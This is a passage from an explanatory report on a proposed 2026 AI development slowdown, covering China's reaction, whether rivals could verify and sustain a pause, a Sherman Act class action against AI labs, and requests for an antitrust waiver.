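TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, a news feature with the same title as the July staff letter, reports that Beijing called the September proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Amodei's essay had warned that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the world, so Beijing unsurprisingly read it as an attempt to keep China behind. Guo rejected the American framing of the problem but left room for international limits on AI.

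The main sign of contact since then is the planned hotline for AI incidents, which would let the governments warn each other about an accident but would not limit what either may build. Two earlier contacts led to no limits on AI training. Officials from the two countries held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

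The Cold War offers a mildly hopeful comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks later. But they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous autumn. There is no sign of a comparable negotiation on AI.

### Whether rivals could hold a pause together

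Many people expect rivalry to defeat any pause. John Strand, who owns an American security firm, told TechRadar that both powers have "enormous incentives to keep moving" and that limits adopted by one country would be hard to maintain. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. The halt to nuclear tests that began in 1958 supports their view, since the United States resumed testing only two weeks after the Soviet Union did.

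The 1963 treaty lasted much longer, partly because it banned only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It exempted underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining.

AI falls between these cases. A large training run needs many thousands of advanced chips, and a few companies make nearly all of them. The data centres use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of most of this. They would find it much harder to tell what a data centre was computing, or to notice researchers discovering how to train a better model with fewer chips. Amodei wants evaluators inside AI companies, like the supervisors who sometimes work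 alongside a bank's staff. They might reassure Americans about American companies, but someone China trusted would also have to see inside those companies, and China would have to accept similar visitors itself.

Fear of losing control of AI could also help sustain a pause. If two rival governments each think that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it, each gains by racing whatever the other does, and will cheat on a pause if it can. If both think that even the winner would probably lose control, each prefers to pause as long as the other does too. Each then needs to trust that the other will stop, and verification can help with that. Strand, though pessimistic, seems to have this second situation in mind when he says that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do the same.

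A safety framework published under Chinese government guidance in September 2025 lists loss of control over AI among the risks. But Trump has called such fears a hoax, and Beijing dismissed the American warnings a year after publishing its own. Neither government acts as if winning the AI race would probably lead to loss of control. A serious accident could change that, and fear alone might then sustain a joint pause for a few months. A pause of several years would need inspections that nobody has set up yet. If only one country paused, its lead would disappear within months, and the pause would probably lose political support.

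### The antitrust suit

The voluntary slowdown already faces a competition lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes Elon Musk's xAI, in a federal court in California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They are asking for a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages, which are three times the losses they can prove (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

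The case rests on section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 law that forbids agreements in restraint of trade. The plaintiffs say that Amodei's essay was an offer and that Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly accepted it the same day. Their complaint relies on press reports and the executives' own words, not on leaked emails or secret witnesses. It cites a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

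The plaintiffs object to rival companies agreeing to progress more slowly than competition would make them, because subscribers would then get less for their money. They accept that any one company may slow down by itself, and they do not claim that the companies invented the danger. They also do not object to companies asking for regulation, which American courts generally protect from antitrust claims.

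The plaintiffs first have to prove that an agreement exists. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* that alleging similar behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own, even to survive a motion to dismiss. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing on how fast to improve their products. In his reply to Amodei, as Huamani quotes it, Altman welcomed a "federal framework" of safety requirements, which sounds more like support for a law than a promise to a competitor.

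Proving a loss may be just as difficult, because the subscribers would have to show that their chatbots improved more slowly than they otherwise would have. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models two days after the suit, but it did so alone and after an accident, and the plaintiffs say that kind of pause is allowed.

If they proved both, the damages could be large. If the slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth 10 percent less, each subscriber would lose $2 a month, and ten million subscribers would together lose $240 million in a year. Treble damages would bring that to $720 million.

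The companies' good intentions might then be a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as a way to prevent cheap and dangerous work. The Court held that a group cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. One antitrust specialist in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's collection *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case arguably stops courts from weighing safety against lost competition. Several others think courts can already tell real safety cooperation from an ordinary restraint of trade.

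By early December 2026, no ruling in the case had been reported. The suit may discourage cooperation even if the plaintiffs lose, because company lawyers will be wary of any conversation about the pace of development while it continues. It poses little threat to a pause ordered by Congress or a regulator, since companies that obey the law have not made an agreement with one another.

### The request for a waiver

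Amodei had foreseen the problem and, in his essay, asked the government to mediate between the laboratories or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver. The plaintiffs cite both remarks to argue that the companies knew the risk, as the request shows, and that going ahead anyway shows intent. That seems unfair to Amodei, who had proposed asking permission first.

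The request met immediate hostility. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the two together could protect them from new competitors. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator and frequent critic of technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

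By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond Amodei's safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* gives the administration's reply in its headline.

Congress had been more receptive earlier in the year. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, must-pass legislation like the bills that carried the offshore drilling ban. But no exemption had become law by the time the subscribers sued.

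Most of the specialists who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that shut out competitors. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the specialists, so their answers are not a survey of the profession.

Companies may not need a new law for much of what they want to do. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Existing law offers several kinds of protection:

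- The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. The letter does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.
- Companies that register a joint research project or a standards body under a 1993 law can limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple.
- The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence in court if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored.

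The third would protect a slowdown best, but it needs support from an administration that has so far opposed slowing down. The first two are better suited to sharing safety research than to agreeing on a pace.

The agencies could also easily withdraw guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that they were preparing new ones. One of the Chamber's contributors preferred guidance to a law partly because officials can change or withdraw it more easily. A new head of either agency could therefore expose companies in a joint slowdown to prosecution by withdrawing the guidance, which would give the most reluctant companies a respectable reason to leave.
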